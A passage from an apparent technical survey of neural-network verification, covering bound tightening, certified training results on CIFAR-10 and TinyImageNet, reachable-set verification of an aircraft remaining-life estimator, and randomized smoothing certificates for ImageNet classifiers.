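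When there is more than one input, a tool can apply a constraint in two ways. Let x₁ and x₂ both range from −1 to 1, with the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, and suppose the tool needs a lower bound on −x₁ − x₂. Without the constraint, the bound is −2. "Relaxed clipping" shrinks the region to the smallest box that contains every allowed point, here −1 to 0 for each input, which raises the bound to 0. "Complete clipping" applies the constraint directly while bounding the neuron and gives the exact answer, 1, but it must repeat this for each neuron it treats. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, recomputing the limits on all hidden neurons took 10 seconds per subproblem, while updating them from a clipped box took 0.3 seconds.

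A cutting plane is an extra linear constraint that removes impossible combinations of neuron values while keeping all the possible ones. In the running example, ReLU(x + 0.5) can never exceed ReLU(x) + 0.5. With this constraint,

f(x) ≥ ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) − 0.5 + 0.6 = ReLU(−x) + 0.1 ≥ 0.1,

and the proof again needs no split. The difficulty is finding useful cuts among the many that are true. GCP-CROWN (2022) can take them from a mixed-integer solver. A later method, BICCOS, derives them from subproblems that the tool has already proved, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, so it needs no outside solver and can handle larger networks.

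Zhou and colleagues measured how much each addition helps. The table shows the share of images proved robust for CNN-B-Adv, a CIFAR-10 network, at a radius of 2/255, and for two networks from the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark.

| Method | CNN-B-Adv | CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 47.0% | 59.5% |
| with BICCOS cuts | 51.0% | 60.5% |
| with BICCOS cuts and clipping | 51.5% | 65.5% |
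| Upper limit | 65.0% | 84.0% |

The CIFAR-100 networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and up to 19 convolutional layers, and the time limit is 100 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues report, for the 2025 competition, that the benchmark's designers removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. The 65.5% success rate therefore applies only to the harder images and does not directly measure the networks' certified accuracy. For CNN-B-Adv, 13.5% of the images remain undecided even with every addition enabled.

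Clipping helps more when the network has few inputs. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems from 7.2 million to 1.5 million.

### The role of graphics processors

Computing a linear bound, like running the network, mostly involves multiplying large matrices. Graphics processors do this well, and they can also bound thousands of subproblems at once because the subproblems don't depend on each other's results. The simplex method works in small steps that each depend on the previous one, so it benefits much less from graphics processors.

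Zhou and colleagues measured the difference by replacing their own clipping step with the commercial solver Gurobi. Even when limited to ten simplex iterations, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round, more than 880 times as long as the clipping step's 0.0028 seconds, for bounds of similar accuracy. On a network that controls a simulated quadrotor, their tool processed 1.1 billion subproblems in about 22 hours, or roughly 14,000 per second. At this rate, bounds that are individually weaker than an exact solver's can still give a better overall result, because the tool can make many more splits.

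Large modern architectures remain hard to verify, even with faster tools. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, uses two networks that have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Clip-and-Verify proved 61% of the cases at a radius of 1/255, again after the designers had removed the easy images.

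### Training a network to be verifiable

How easily a tool can prove a property depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute. Consider another network:

h(x) = 0.1 + ReLU(−x) + ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x + 0.5)).

For every x from −1 to 1, h(x) equals f(x). But h adds both of its outer ReLU terms, which are never negative, so interval bounds immediately prove that h(x) ≥ 0.1. Certified training aims to find weights that make a property easy to prove in this way.

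Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training images. Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each image within the radius, usually with the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), and then reduces the loss on the changed image. Since the search can miss the worst change, this loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss. Certified training computes guaranteed bounds on the margins and reduces the loss at the worst margins those bounds allow, which is never lower than the true worst-case loss.

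Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds has so far given worse results. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a comparison of certified training methods, note that the most effective training uses the loosest bounds, plain intervals. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss jump or change sharply when the weights change slightly, which makes it hard to reduce with gradient methods. Interval bounds give a smoother loss, and training changes the network until even these bounds are fairly tight.

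Pure interval training restricts the network severely, so recent methods mix it with adversarial training. MTL-IBP uses the loss

(1 − w) · (loss on the attacked image) + w · (loss from interval bounds),

where w sets the balance. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, change the first part. They train an adversarially robust "teacher" network and then train a "student" to give, on the attacked image, the class probabilities that the teacher gives on the original. On a dataset of small images in 200 classes, TinyImageNet, they tried eight values of w from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Lowering w improved ordinary accuracy throughout and at first improved certified accuracy too, but below some point the network became hard to verify and certified accuracy fell sharply.

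The results below are for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. All the networks use the same seven-layer convolutional design. The figures for the student come from Melis and colleagues, who call their method AD-CERT. The other figures come from Mao and colleagues, who allowed the verifier 1,000 seconds per image.

| Training method | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and no attack succeeds | Certified |
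|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27% | – | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Interval bounds only | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

The true share of robust images lies between the third and fourth columns. For the network trained only on interval bounds, the two figures are almost equal, so the verifier settled nearly every case. For the adversarially trained network, the true share could be anywhere up to 72.41%. That network may well be more robust than the AD-CERT network, but nobody can prove it. The "about 0%" is a rough figure because the test stopped after the verifier failed on the first ten images. A verifier that could prove one image in five robust would still fail on ten in a row about 11% of the time. The results for CNN-B-Adv show that proofs are possible for smaller adversarially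 trained networks.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

On unchanged CIFAR-10 images, accuracy falls from 91.27% with ordinary training to 79.21% with AD-CERT. At a radius of 8/255, it falls much further, to 53.69%, and AD-CERT certifies 35.84% of images. On TinyImageNet, at a radius of 1/255, AD-CERT classifies 40.06% of unchanged images correctly and certifies 28.19%, while ordinary training of the same design classifies 47.96% correctly. AD-CERT does much better on handwritten digits, classifying 98.85% of unchanged images correctly and certifying 93.98% at a radius of 0.3, more than a quarter of the full brightness range. A digit is nearly black and white, so it remains recognisable after a large change in brightness.

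SortNet, a different kind of network, does better at 8/255, where it certifies 40.39%. It is designed so that no output changes by more than the largest change in any input. If the correct class leads every other by more than 2ε, changing each input by up to ε cannot change the label, so no search is needed. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes methods of this type as the undisputed leaders at 8/255. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies only 56.94%.

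Comparisons between methods need caution, because each can trade one kind of accuracy for the other. CC-Dist, an earlier method that also learns from a robust teacher, classifies 81.55% of unchanged images correctly and certifies 64.60% at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is half a percentage point lower than AD-CERT's, but its ordinary accuracy is 2.3 points higher, and many users would prefer that balance. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy was 59.80%. Their own method scored 65.08% in one comparison and 65.20% in another. That 0.12-point difference is noticeable because the method's average lead over the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is only 0.37 points.

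Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore compare whole ranges of trade-offs. They ran 300 training trials per method and task with automatically chosen settings and kept the networks that no other trial beat on both measures. Older methods performed much better than their published figures suggested, and at 8/255 the newer ones gave only marginal gains. Mao and colleagues also report a small difference, with 35.28% certified for pure interval training and 35.41% for MTL-IBP.

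Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also criticise the field's common practice of choosing training settings by their results on the test images. When they repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments using a separate set of images for this choice, every method's range of results was worse. Certified accuracies obtained in the usual way therefore overstate how many new images a tool could certify, although each individual proof remains valid.

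The proofs also take a lot of computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the ranking of the networks unchanged. A researcher comparing networks therefore has good reason to use the shorter limit, but an engineer who needs a verdict on particular images may still want the longer one.

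### What the proofs cover

A certified accuracy of 65.08% describes a list of images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and the AD-CERT results divide them as follows:

- 65.08% are classified correctly and proved robust at 2/255.
- 3.31% are classified correctly and remain undecided, with neither a proof nor a successful attack.
- 10.82% are classified correctly, but an attack within 2/255 changes the label.
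- 20.79% are classified wrongly before anyone changes them.

The strongest claim about the network alone is that no change of up to 2/255 per colour value alters the label of any image in the first group. An assurance case that relies on this claim should keep the list of those images as well as the percentage.

The proofs cover only the photographs on the list. The percentage can be used as a statistical estimate for new photographs from the same source, provided nobody used the test images to choose the training settings. A component could also compute a quick bound for each new image while in service and raise an alarm when the proof fails. But a successful proof would show only that the label is stable, not that it is correct, since even a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust.

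Rain, blur and changes in lighting mostly produce images outside the region. Suppose an object with brightness 200 stands against a background of 50, on a scale from 0 to 255. A slight blur that averages two neighbouring pixels at the object's edge changes each by 75 levels, more than 37 times the radius of 2/255. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes some values by 150. Even brightening the whole image by three levels, which few people would notice, exceeds the radius.

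### Whether small perturbations matter for safety

These examples are a strong reason not to use small-radius proofs as evidence that a vision component is safe outdoors. The set of images within 2/255 of a given image is mathematically convenient, but it is not based on a study of what goes wrong in front of a camera. An attacker who can alter every pixel independently has access to the image data and could often replace the whole picture.

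Defenders of these proofs argue that if a change of one brightness level makes a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit, something is wrong with the classifier whatever the weather. Sensor noise, image compression or a different program for resizing pictures can also cause changes of this size without an attacker. A proof bounds the network's sensitivity to all of them together, including combinations that no tester would think of. The verifier can also find the largest radius it can prove for each image. Engineers can use the images with a very small radius to see where the network's decisions are fragile and where more training data might help.

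Both arguments can be right because they concern different uses. A counterexample at 1/255 is good evidence against a component, but a "holds" verdict at that radius is weak evidence for it unless the requirements include a disturbance of that size. If the camera's specification limits noise to one level per colour value, a proof at 1/255 covers noise within that limit for the images tested. The engineer still has to show that the specification is accurate and that the tested images represent the operational design domain.

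The disagreement has practical consequences for certified training. A team that adopts it accepts more errors on undisturbed images in return for proofs about tiny disturbances. If rain and blur cause most of the danger, this could make the component less safe. Certified training would be more worthwhile if it also helped with larger disturbances, and Mao and colleagues see potential for better performance on images unlike the training data. A team would have to test this on its own kind of rain and blur, because the robustness proofs cover only tiny disturbances.

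### Camera movement and other physical changes

Some researchers have tried to replace the pixel radius with a physical disturbance. The MetaRoom benchmark, described by Kaulen and colleagues, covers classifiers that recognise 20 kinds of indoor objects for robots. It uses a dense three-dimensional map of a room to work out what the camera would see as it moves forwards and backwards or turns about one axis. For each pixel, it records the lowest and highest value during the movement, and the verifier checks every image between these limits. The networks have four or six convolutional layers and between 466,000 and 7.4 million parameters.

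This gives the region a physical meaning, but the movements are tiny. The examples in the benchmark's description are a shift of 0.00001 m and a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers that distance in 20 microseconds.

In principle, many small proofs can be joined to cover a larger range. Each one spans 0.00002 m in total, so covering a centimetre along one line would take 500 proofs, and covering a one-centimetre cube would take 125 million, without including rotation. Larger steps would need fewer proofs, but the limits for each pixel would widen and the proofs would become harder. The limits also let all 5,376 colour values vary independently, although the real camera moves in only one way at a time. A "holds" verdict therefore covers every real view in the range, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position could produce.

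Another benchmark in the same competition puts a second network in front of the classifier. This second network has learned to slant handwritten digits realistically, and a few numbers control how it slants them. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks all control settings within a given distance of a typical setting. A few numbers can therefore describe a large change in the pixels. A "holds" verdict applies only to slanted digits that the second network can generate, and separate tests are needed to show whether real handwriting slants in the same way.

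## A remaining-life estimator for aircraft parts and the range of its outputs

The user of an image classifier mostly wants to know whether its label can change, but the user of a network that estimates a quantity also needs to know how far the estimate can move. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft equipment, trained three networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part such as a bearing. It offered them as a benchmark, which appears in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) and was still in use in 2026.

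The networks take as input a window of sensor data, made up of 400 to 800 measurements from several sensors at successive moments. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, in convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU activations. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) give the address where anyone can download the networks, the test data, examples of the properties and the procedures that generate those properties.

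Airlines commonly service parts at fixed intervals. An estimate of remaining life would let them service a part when its condition requires it, and Kaulen and colleagues list longer intervals between inspections among the expected savings. An estimate that is too low leads to an unnecessary replacement, and one that is too high can leave a worn bearing in the aircraft. The danger depends on the rest of the maintenance plan. Mechanics who still inspect the bearing at fixed intervals may notice the wear anyway, but if the airline has dropped those inspections because of the estimate, they may not look in time.

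Reachable-set methods suit this kind of output. They propagate the whole input region through the network layer by layer and return the set of possible outputs, or an enclosure of it. An engineer can compare that set with several requirements at once. For safety, the upper end of the set matters most, because it limits how much the network could overestimate the remaining life.

### Zonotopes and shared uncertainty

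Suppose two sensors have the same calibration error, so that both readings equal 1 + 0.1e, where e is an unknown number from −1 to 1. Their difference is exactly 0 for every e. Interval arithmetic uses only the range of each reading, 0.9 to 1.1, so it gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference.

A zonotope keeps track of e. It is a set of the form

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + eₖgₖ, with each eᵢ from −1 to 1.

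The centre c is a list of values, one for each input or neuron. Each generator gᵢ is a list of the same length that describes how one source of uncertainty moves all the values together. Convolutional and fully connected layers only multiply and add, so a tool can apply them to the centre and the generators without losing accuracy.

In the Collins networks, only the ReLUs can make a zonotope too large. If a ReLU's input z is never negative or never positive, the ReLU is linear and the result stays exact. If z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the tool encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

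ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μe′, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −λl/2.

The new unknown e′, also from −1 to 1, accounts for the gap between the lines.

In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.6 and x runs from −1 to 1, so x = e. The three ReLUs become:

- ReLU(x) = 0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25e₁
- ReLU(−x) = −0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25e₂
- ReLU(x + 0.5) = 0.75e + 0.5625 + 0.1875e₃

Adding them up gives

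f(x) = 0.5375 − 0.75e + 0.25e₁ + 0.25e₂ − 0.1875e₃,

which ranges from −0.9 to 1.975. The terms 0.5e and −0.5e have cancelled, as the calibration errors did. This lowers the upper end from 2.6, the interval result, to 1.975. The lower end is no better than with intervals, because the zonotope treats e₁, e₂ and e₃ as unrelated although all three depend on x. The property "f(x) is above 0" remains undecided.

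### Star sets and the step through a ReLU

A star set adds constraints to the same kind of formula. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as all points

c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ for which Pα ≤ q.

The matrix P and the vector q define linear inequalities on α₁ to αₘ. A zonotope is the special case in which the inequalities only require each αᵢ to be between −1 and 1.

The extra constraints make an exact step through a ReLU possible. If the input z can have either sign, the tool splits the star in two. One copy gets the constraint z ≥ 0 and keeps z as the output, and the other gets z ≤ 0 and has output 0. In the running example, with x = α, this leaves three stars, apart from some that are empty or contain a single point:

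- for α from −1 to −0.5, the output is 0.6 − α, which runs from 1.1 to 1.6
- for α from −0.5 to 0, the output is 0.1 − 2α, which runs from 0.1 to 1.1
- for α from 0 to 1, the output is 0.1.

Together, the stars give the exact range, 0.1 to 1.6. But every ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative can double the number of stars, and Tumlin and colleagues note that this exponential growth can make exact analysis intractable for large networks.

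An approximate step avoids the split by introducing a new variable y for the ReLU's output, with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the upper line from the linear bounds used for image classifiers. These three lines form a triangle around the ReLU. On the running example, they give a range of −0.15 to 1.6, and the lower end equals the best result of those linear bounds.

| Method | Range of f(x) |
|---|---|
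| Intervals | −0.9 to 2.6 |
| Zonotope | −0.9 to 1.975 |
| Star set, approximate step | −0.15 to 1.6 |
| Star sets, exact step | 0.1 to 1.6 |

Star sets are tighter than zonotopes but take more computation. A tool finds the range of a zonotope by adding up absolute values, whereas for a star set it has to solve a linear program for each limit of the range.

Exact star sets can also give every counterexample. Suppose the requirement were f(x) ≥ 0.5. The first star meets it. The second violates it where 0.1 − 2α < 0.5, or α > −0.2, and the third violates it everywhere. The counterexamples are therefore all x above −0.2. NNV can compute and draw such sets. An engineer could use one to see which combinations of readings make a remaining-life estimator's output too high. Most verifiers would supply only a single example.

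### The tools that compute these sets

NNV and nnenum, from Stony Brook University, mainly use star sets. nnenum uses several levels of approximation but is still complete for ReLU networks. One of NNV's modes runs a low-compute zonotope analysis as a filter before the star computation. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, sends many zonotopes through the network at once on a graphics processor and repeatedly narrows down the part of the input region that could still be unsafe.

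PyRAT also uses zonotopes, and its developers describe it as a tool for abstract interpretation, a general theory for analysing programs. This kind of analysis replaces single values with sets that have a simple description. It also replaces each operation with a version that works on sets and whose result contains every value the original could produce. If this is true of every layer, the final set contains every possible output of the network, so a "holds" verdict is correct even if the set is much too large. Developers can write such versions for operations other than ReLU, and PyRAT has them for the sigmoid, softmax and floor functions as well as for ReLU.

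### Robustness, monotonicity and if-then ranges

The benchmark contains robustness, monotonicity and if-then properties. Kaulen and colleagues give the size of the input changes for the first two, but no figures for the ranges in the if-then properties.

The robustness property requires the estimate to stay close to its original value when between 2 and 16 inputs in a window of real test data change by 5% to 40% and the rest stay fixed. Even 16 inputs are at most 4% of the total. This region may be too small to cover a drifting sensor, which would affect all of its readings in the window, possibly more than 16. The description does not say what the percentages refer to. For a reading of 2 on a scale from 0 to 100, a 5% change could mean 0.1 or 5.

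The meaning of "robustness" differs between communities. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a talk from Collins, uses "stability" for the response to small disturbances around training data and "robustness" for the response to inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain. A competition result on "robustness" is therefore evidence of stability in Cofer's sense, and the assurance case needs other evidence about the response near the boundary.

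For monotonicity, the inputs shift in one direction by 5% to 20% from a given point. Such a rule is meant to ensure that signs of heavier wear do not raise the estimate. The exact formula matters here as well, because a note in Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, uses the word for the sequence of values that one indicator takes over the time window, not for how the estimate responds to that indicator.

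An if-then property requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. An invented example is "if every vibration reading in the window is above 8, the estimate is at most 50 hours". The benchmark includes several if-then properties, which are harder to prove when the input ranges are wider.

### What the tools decided

The 2026 benchmark has 62 instances, built from the three networks and 41 property files. The time limits total six hours, an average of just under six minutes per instance. Ladner and colleagues report the following verdicts, which exclude Agate because of its faulty counterexamples.

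| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV, n2v, PyRAT, Vibecheck | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CORA | 45 | 0 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1 | 17 | 44 |

All seven tools in the first row decided every instance. nnenum did this without a graphics processor, and n2v, a new Python successor to NNV, decided every instance here although it solved only 63% of the ACAS Xu instances. The benchmark is therefore no longer difficult. The small number of changing inputs probably helps, because a tool can split a region with a few free inputs much more easily than one with thousands.

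SobolBox, which relies on sampling, found all 17 counterexamples, so good testing would have exposed the violations in this benchmark. The verifiers' main contribution is the 45 proofs. The published totals do not show how many violations there were of each of the three types of property. They are also not an estimate of how often the networks fail in service, since the benchmark's designers chose the disturbances and varied their size.

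Collins also studied the estimator with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees aircraft certification in Europe. Their joint report of April 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), concerns estimating the remaining life of bearings in airborne equipment for maintenance on the ground. According to Cofer, it covers stability, robustness and monotonicity, statistical checks on data quality, and how well the tools scale. EASA's summary, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of the agency's certification objectives. It gives no count of verdicts and says that the tools' scalability and applicability need further development.

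That reservation still applies after the complete results of 2026. The networks had at most 262,000 parameters, and the robustness properties left most of a sensor window unchanged. Verification could still be too difficult for a larger estimator or for a disturbance of the whole window.

### One supported claim and the effect of an unknown

The results support this claim about the networks alone:

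In each of the 45 proved instances, the named network meets the output condition at every real-valued input in the stated region.

The claim assumes that the tools are sound on these instances, which is well supported because eight tools from six teams each proved 45 instances without a penalty. The tools are not fully independent, since one team wrote both NNV and n2v and another wrote nnenum and Vibecheck. To apply the claim to the component in an aircraft maintenance system, an engineer must also show that the system uses the same network files, that its pre-processing maps sensor readings onto the stated regions, and that rounding on its hardware does not push an estimate past a limit.

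An instance with an "unknown" verdict should be left out of the claim but kept on a list of open cases, because the verdict doesn't indicate whether the property is true or false. CORA left 17 instances open, and an engineer who counted them as probably true would have been wrong each time, because all 17 properties turned out to be false.

In another experiment, Tumlin and colleagues let the weights in one layer of a digit classifier vary by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, about the rounding error of 8-bit storage. Star sets proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images, while an earlier method proved only 13. The classification was therefore safe for at least 56 of the images that the earlier method reported as unknown.

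An engineer can respond by trying another tool, allowing more time or splitting the region. Kirov and colleagues, for example, combine two methods, using abstract interpretation for proofs and simulation to look for violations. The engineer can also shrink the region, but must then narrow the claim to match, because a proof for shifts of up to 10% does not support a claim about 20%. If the case remains unresolved and the safety argument depends on it, the maintenance plan has to compensate, for example with a fixed inspection date that no estimate can postpone.

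For each of the 17 refuted instances, the engineer also has to decide whether the counterexample could occur in service and, if so, whether to retrain the network or restrict its use.

### Domain rules compared with a pixel radius

A monotonicity rule can come from the physics of the part, unlike a pixel radius of 2/255. A bearing does not repair itself, so more wear should not give it a longer remaining life. Engineers can state this rule before they train any network, and they can explain to a regulator that a violation would mean the network predicts a longer life because the bearing looks worse. The shift can also be large, since the rule should hold for both small and large increases in wear.

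For these reasons, a proof of monotonicity is stronger evidence about the intended behaviour than a proof of robustness within an arbitrary radius, but it still covers only one kind of error. A network that always outputs "100 hours" satisfies the rule, because its estimate never rises with wear. It would fail the if-then property from the invented example, which requires an estimate of at most 50 hours for a heavily vibrating bearing. It is therefore best to check the different types of property together.

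A domain rule can also be wrong. If vibration falls for a while because the edges of a fresh crack wear smooth, the lower reading does not mean the bearing is healthier. A network that had learned this from the data would violate a rule that ties the estimate to vibration, and the rule would need correcting. Someone who knows the part has to justify the rule, and the assurance case should record the justification.

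### Why proofs around sampled points remain local

The full monotonicity rule applies to every pair of inputs in the operational design domain. Kirov and colleagues replace such global properties with local ones around the points of the test dataset, so that existing tools can check them efficiently. They describe the local properties as representative, but leave it to future work to calculate how closely they approximate the global one.

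Suppose a single wear indicator w runs from 0 to 10, and a tool proves the rule around the sampled values 2, 5 and 8 for upward shifts of up to 20%. The proofs cover the ranges 2 to 2.4, 5 to 6 and 8 to 9.6, which make up 30% of the indicator's range. The estimate could jump from 40 to 90 hours between w = 6.5 and w = 7, and all three proofs would still be correct.

Errors can go undetected even inside a covered range. The easiest way to write a local rule is to run the network once at the sampled point and require that no shifted input gives a higher estimate. Suppose the estimate is 60 hours at w = 5, 40 hours at 5.5 and 55 hours at 6. The last two estimates satisfy the local rule because both are below 60, even though the estimate rises by 15 hours as the wear increases from 5.5 to 6.

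To exclude this, a verifier has to compare two copies of the network whose inputs can both vary. Zonotopes are useful because the copies can share their unknowns. For example, if the estimate is 100 − 5w, with w = 5 + e and an increase in wear of d = 0.5 + 0.5e₂ (between 0 and 1), the two estimates are 75 − 5e and 72.5 − 5e − 2.5e₂. Subtracting the first from the second gives −2.5 − 2.5e₂, which is never above 0, so the rule holds. Intervals put the first estimate between 70 and 80 and the second between 65 and 80. Those ranges allow an increase of up to 10 hours, so they could not prove the rule.

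The new version of the VNN-LIB format can express such comparisons, and the 2026 competition included 50 monotonicity instances for ACAS Xu networks. PyRAT's developers say their tool can handle the new kinds of property because it uses zonotopes that track relations between inputs and networks. A proof of this kind covers every pair of inputs in its region, but the region can be a small neighbourhood.

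If-then properties do not depend on a sampled window, and an engineer can choose their input ranges to match an operating condition. Covering the whole domain with them is impractical, because cutting the range of each of 400 inputs in half would already produce 2⁴⁰⁰ boxes. Most of those boxes contain combinations of readings that no real bearing would produce, so the engineer needs a justified description of the combinations that can occur before choosing which ranges to check.

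## Large classifiers and claims that hold with a stated probability

A classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, can have 87 million parameters, more than 300 times as many as the largest remaining-life network. It reads 150,528 colour values from an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Tools have improved since then, but they still mostly cannot produce exact proofs for an ordinary ImageNet classifier at a useful radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, certify ImageNet networks with one to two billion parameters, but only networks specially designed, like SortNet, so that they cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs.

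Sampling works for any network that an engineer can run, but it gives a weaker claim than a sound verifier does. A statistical bound comes with a confidence level because an unlucky random draw can make the bound false. At 99.9% confidence, the procedure gives a false result in at most one run in a thousand. Some methods weaken the claim further by covering only most inputs instead of every input.

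### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns a network into a new classifier, which makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, has the network classify them, and returns the most common class. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for each colour value on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Distances here are Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), whereas the CIFAR-10 proofs limited the change to each colour value separately.

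Suppose the network gives class A to a noisy copy of image x with probability p, and an attacker then moves x by a distance d. Cohen and colleagues ask which network would lose the most votes for A. They show that it is one whose classes meet at a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Along the line of the move, the noise is an ordinary normal distribution, so this boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. After the move, A's share of the votes is

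Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

which stays above one half as long as d is smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Every other network gives A at least this many votes, so A wins for every change smaller than R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that knowing p alone is not enough to guarantee a larger radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, such as 100, and take the most common class as A.
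2. Classify n fresh copies and count the votes for A.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A and the radius R. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because reusing the first step's votes would overstate the share of a class that had won by luck.

If each copy receives the winning class with probability p, all n copies receive it with probability pⁿ. When all n copies agree, ruling out every p for which pⁿ is below α gives the lower bound p ≥ α^(1/n). For 1,000 agreeing copies and α = 0.001, this gives p ≥ 0.9931. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 2.46, or about 1.23.

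The radius grows slowly with the number of copies, reaching about 1.91 with 100,000 agreeing copies. If just 10 of the 1,000 copies get another label, the bound on p drops to about 0.976 and the radius from 1.23 to 0.99. Raising the confidence reduces the radius less. An engineer who wants 99.9% confidence that the certificates for 500 images are all true can divide α by 500, which reduces the radius for 1,000 agreeing copies only from 1.23 to 1.11.

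A radius of 1.23 allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1 as a change of 255 brightness levels in one pixel or 8 levels in each of 1,000 pixels. Spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values, a radius of 1.23 allows a change of about 0.8 levels per value. It does not cover every image within 1/255 of the original in the maximum norm, which allows each value to change by one level, because changing every value by that much gives a Euclidean distance of 1.52.

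### A guarantee for the smoothed classifier only

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the network that classifies the noisy copies. An example is the network g from the first section, which has a narrow dip at x = 0. If the two classes are "above 0" and "not above 0", g puts x = 0 in the second class, since g(0) = −0.1. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of 0 lands in the dip about once in 2,500 draws, so a run of 1,000 copies misses it about two times in three. When that happens, the procedure returns "above 0" with a radius of 1.23. This is true of the smoothed classifier, which returns "above 0" on the whole interval from −1 to 1, but false of g, for which an exact solver would return "violated".

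A team that relies on the certificate must therefore deploy the smoothed classifier, including the noise and the vote. In service, the component classifies noisy copies of the input and returns the winning class if its lead is statistically clear. Cohen and colleagues set the threshold so that this step returns a wrong winner with probability at most α. If α is 0.001 both here and in the certificate, the chance that an altered image within the radius gets a different class is at most 0.2%.

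The component can also abstain, and an attacker can force it to by bringing two classes close to a tie. On unaltered ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds in 2019, and a certificate from 100,000 copies took 110 seconds. A vehicle that needs several decisions per second could not wait for the certificate. Its designers would also have to decide what the vehicle does when the component abstains.

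### ImageNet results in 2019 and 2025

In the 2019 experiments, smoothing certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, and Cohen and colleagues knew of no other certified defence that had worked on ImageNet. Heavy noise was the main obstacle. Noise with σ = 0.5 typically changes a colour value by about 127 levels, and even a network trained on noisy images misclassifies many images this noisy.

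Later methods remove noise from each copy before classifying it. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) do this with a 552-million-parameter diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to remove noise, and pass the result to an 87-million-parameter classifier. The diffusion model sometimes misestimates the noise and distorts the image, so they train the classifier on noise chosen to produce the distortions that are hardest to classify.

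| Radius | 2019: certified | 2019: correct on unchanged images | 2025: certified | 2025: correct on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 40% | 68% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 29% | 68% |

The gain since 2019 is too large to be due to sampling error, but the exact figures for 2025 are uncertain because they come from only 100 test images. A result of 74 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 82%. The previous version of the method reached 68% at the same radius, so some of the lead that Hedayatnia and colleagues report could be due to the choice of images.

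The number of copies also limits the radius. The experiments used 10,000 copies per image and σ of at most 1. At these settings, no image can get a radius above 3.2, and an image reaches 3.0 only if at most three of its copies get a different label.

### Guarantees on average over inputs

Running the network thousands of times per image takes too much computation for many uses. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation by nearly a factor of ten by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network near the image. Anyone who uses these certificates as evidence would need to check how the method accounts for the error of that approximation.

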